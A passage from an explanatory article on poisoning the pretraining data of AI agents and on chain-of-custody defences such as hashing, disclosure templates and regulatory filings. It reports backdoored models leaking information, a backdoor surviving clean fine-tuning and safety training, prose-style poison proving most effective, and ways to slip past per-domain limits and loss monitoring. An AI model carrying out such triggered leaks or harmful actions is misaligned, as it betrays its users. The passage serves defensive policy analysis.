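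Grading would make an attacker's work harder. A hundred poisoned traces made the shop agent leak information 97% of the time. The pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents, and a weaker version with 2,500 rarely worked. The experiments differ in many ways, but an attacker who can't reach the fine-tuning data appears to need far more material to make an agent take a harmful action.

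The weakness is that attackers can choose which grade to attack, and the looser one would easily have room for the 250 documents the gibberish attack needed.

Fine-tuning on well-kept data may not undo the effects of poisoned pretraining data. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor survived clean data at every later stage of training. In the largest model, neither training on safety preferences nor reinforcement learning noticeably weakened it. Strict custody of the later data would have correctly certified all of it as clean, even though the model still had the backdoor.

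The poison that survived was also harder to filter. Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software fix, that stated the rule as a fact. The backdoor worked on 3.2% of requests when planted through the imitation conversations and 92.7% when planted through the prose. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief about what a situation calls for.

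Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues did not include this stage and say its effect on the poison is unknown. If a long stage of well-documented text weakened backdoors, graded custody could still work, because strict rules for that stage would protect against some of the poison that the looser rules let in.

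A developer could also limit how much it takes from any unknown source, which might stop a casual attacker. With a limit of five pages per domain, an attacker would need 50 domains to plant 250 pages, which would cost about $500 at $10 per domain. But blogs on a shared host are free. The developer would have to either treat the whole host as one source, which would exclude nearly all of its blogs, or count each blog separately, which would make the attack nearly free.

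Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security, but they consider monitoring the agent's actions a more practical defense because nobody can guarantee clean data. A program can stop an agent from downloading and running an unknown script even if nobody has identified which of 100 billion documents led the agent to try it.

### What authorities ask for

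In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary joint guidance on AI data security that is closer to forensic custody than any other official advice. They recommend tracking where data came from, using hashes to check that it hasn't changed, and signing each revision.

RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends more general controls, such as isolating training systems, giving staff only the access they need and checking test datasets for tampering. It also suggests watching for anomalies in the training loss. This could reveal a large or clumsy attack but is unlikely to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents, given that the models Hu and colleagues trained on 0.1% poison scored within a point of clean ones on standard tests.

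The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The Commission can enforce this requirement from August 2026. For text they crawled themselves, companies list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content came from each. An attacker's new website with 250 pages would be far too small to appear on that list.

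Outsiders learn from disclosure what kinds of material went into a model, while custody lets whoever holds the data establish where each item came from and what happened to it. A company could keep excellent records and publish nothing, or publish a long list of sources without knowing who last edited its files.

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares what developers reveal about pretraining, and its measures show how much disclosure can differ from custody. A developer can report the size of its data and the mix of languages and subjects from a few summary statistics. The paper also measures whether a named outside party has direct access to the data, which is more useful for custody because an outsider with access can compute and keep hashes. Another measure is whether outsiders could rebuild the dataset from its description. This can mislead for web text, since someone who downloads the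 same addresses a year later may get different pages.

Some open projects disclose their data sources in detail. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) accounts for every source used to train its model, Soofi S, including how many tokens each supplied and how often they were repeated. The only source it reports just in aggregate is a commercially licensed collection that made up 1.3% of the first phase. That collection came from a supplier under contract, so it may well have a better chain of custody than the openly available web text used alongside it.

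*Apertus 1.5* (2026) goes further towards custody, because its developers published a summary on the European template and also identified the exact version of every dataset they used. Anyone can obtain and examine those versions. If someone later finds poison in one of them, other developers can tell at once whether they used the same version. However, according to a review of attacks on AI agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), hashes, signatures and similar records improve transparency but "do not independently establish behavioral safety".

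A regulator that wanted custody as well as disclosure could start by requiring each developer to file the root of a hash tree for every training stage before that stage begins. This would cost very little. Each filing would be 64 characters long and would reveal no trade secrets or copyrighted text. If a backdoor were discovered two years later, investigators could check whether the data the developer handed over matched the data it had registered.
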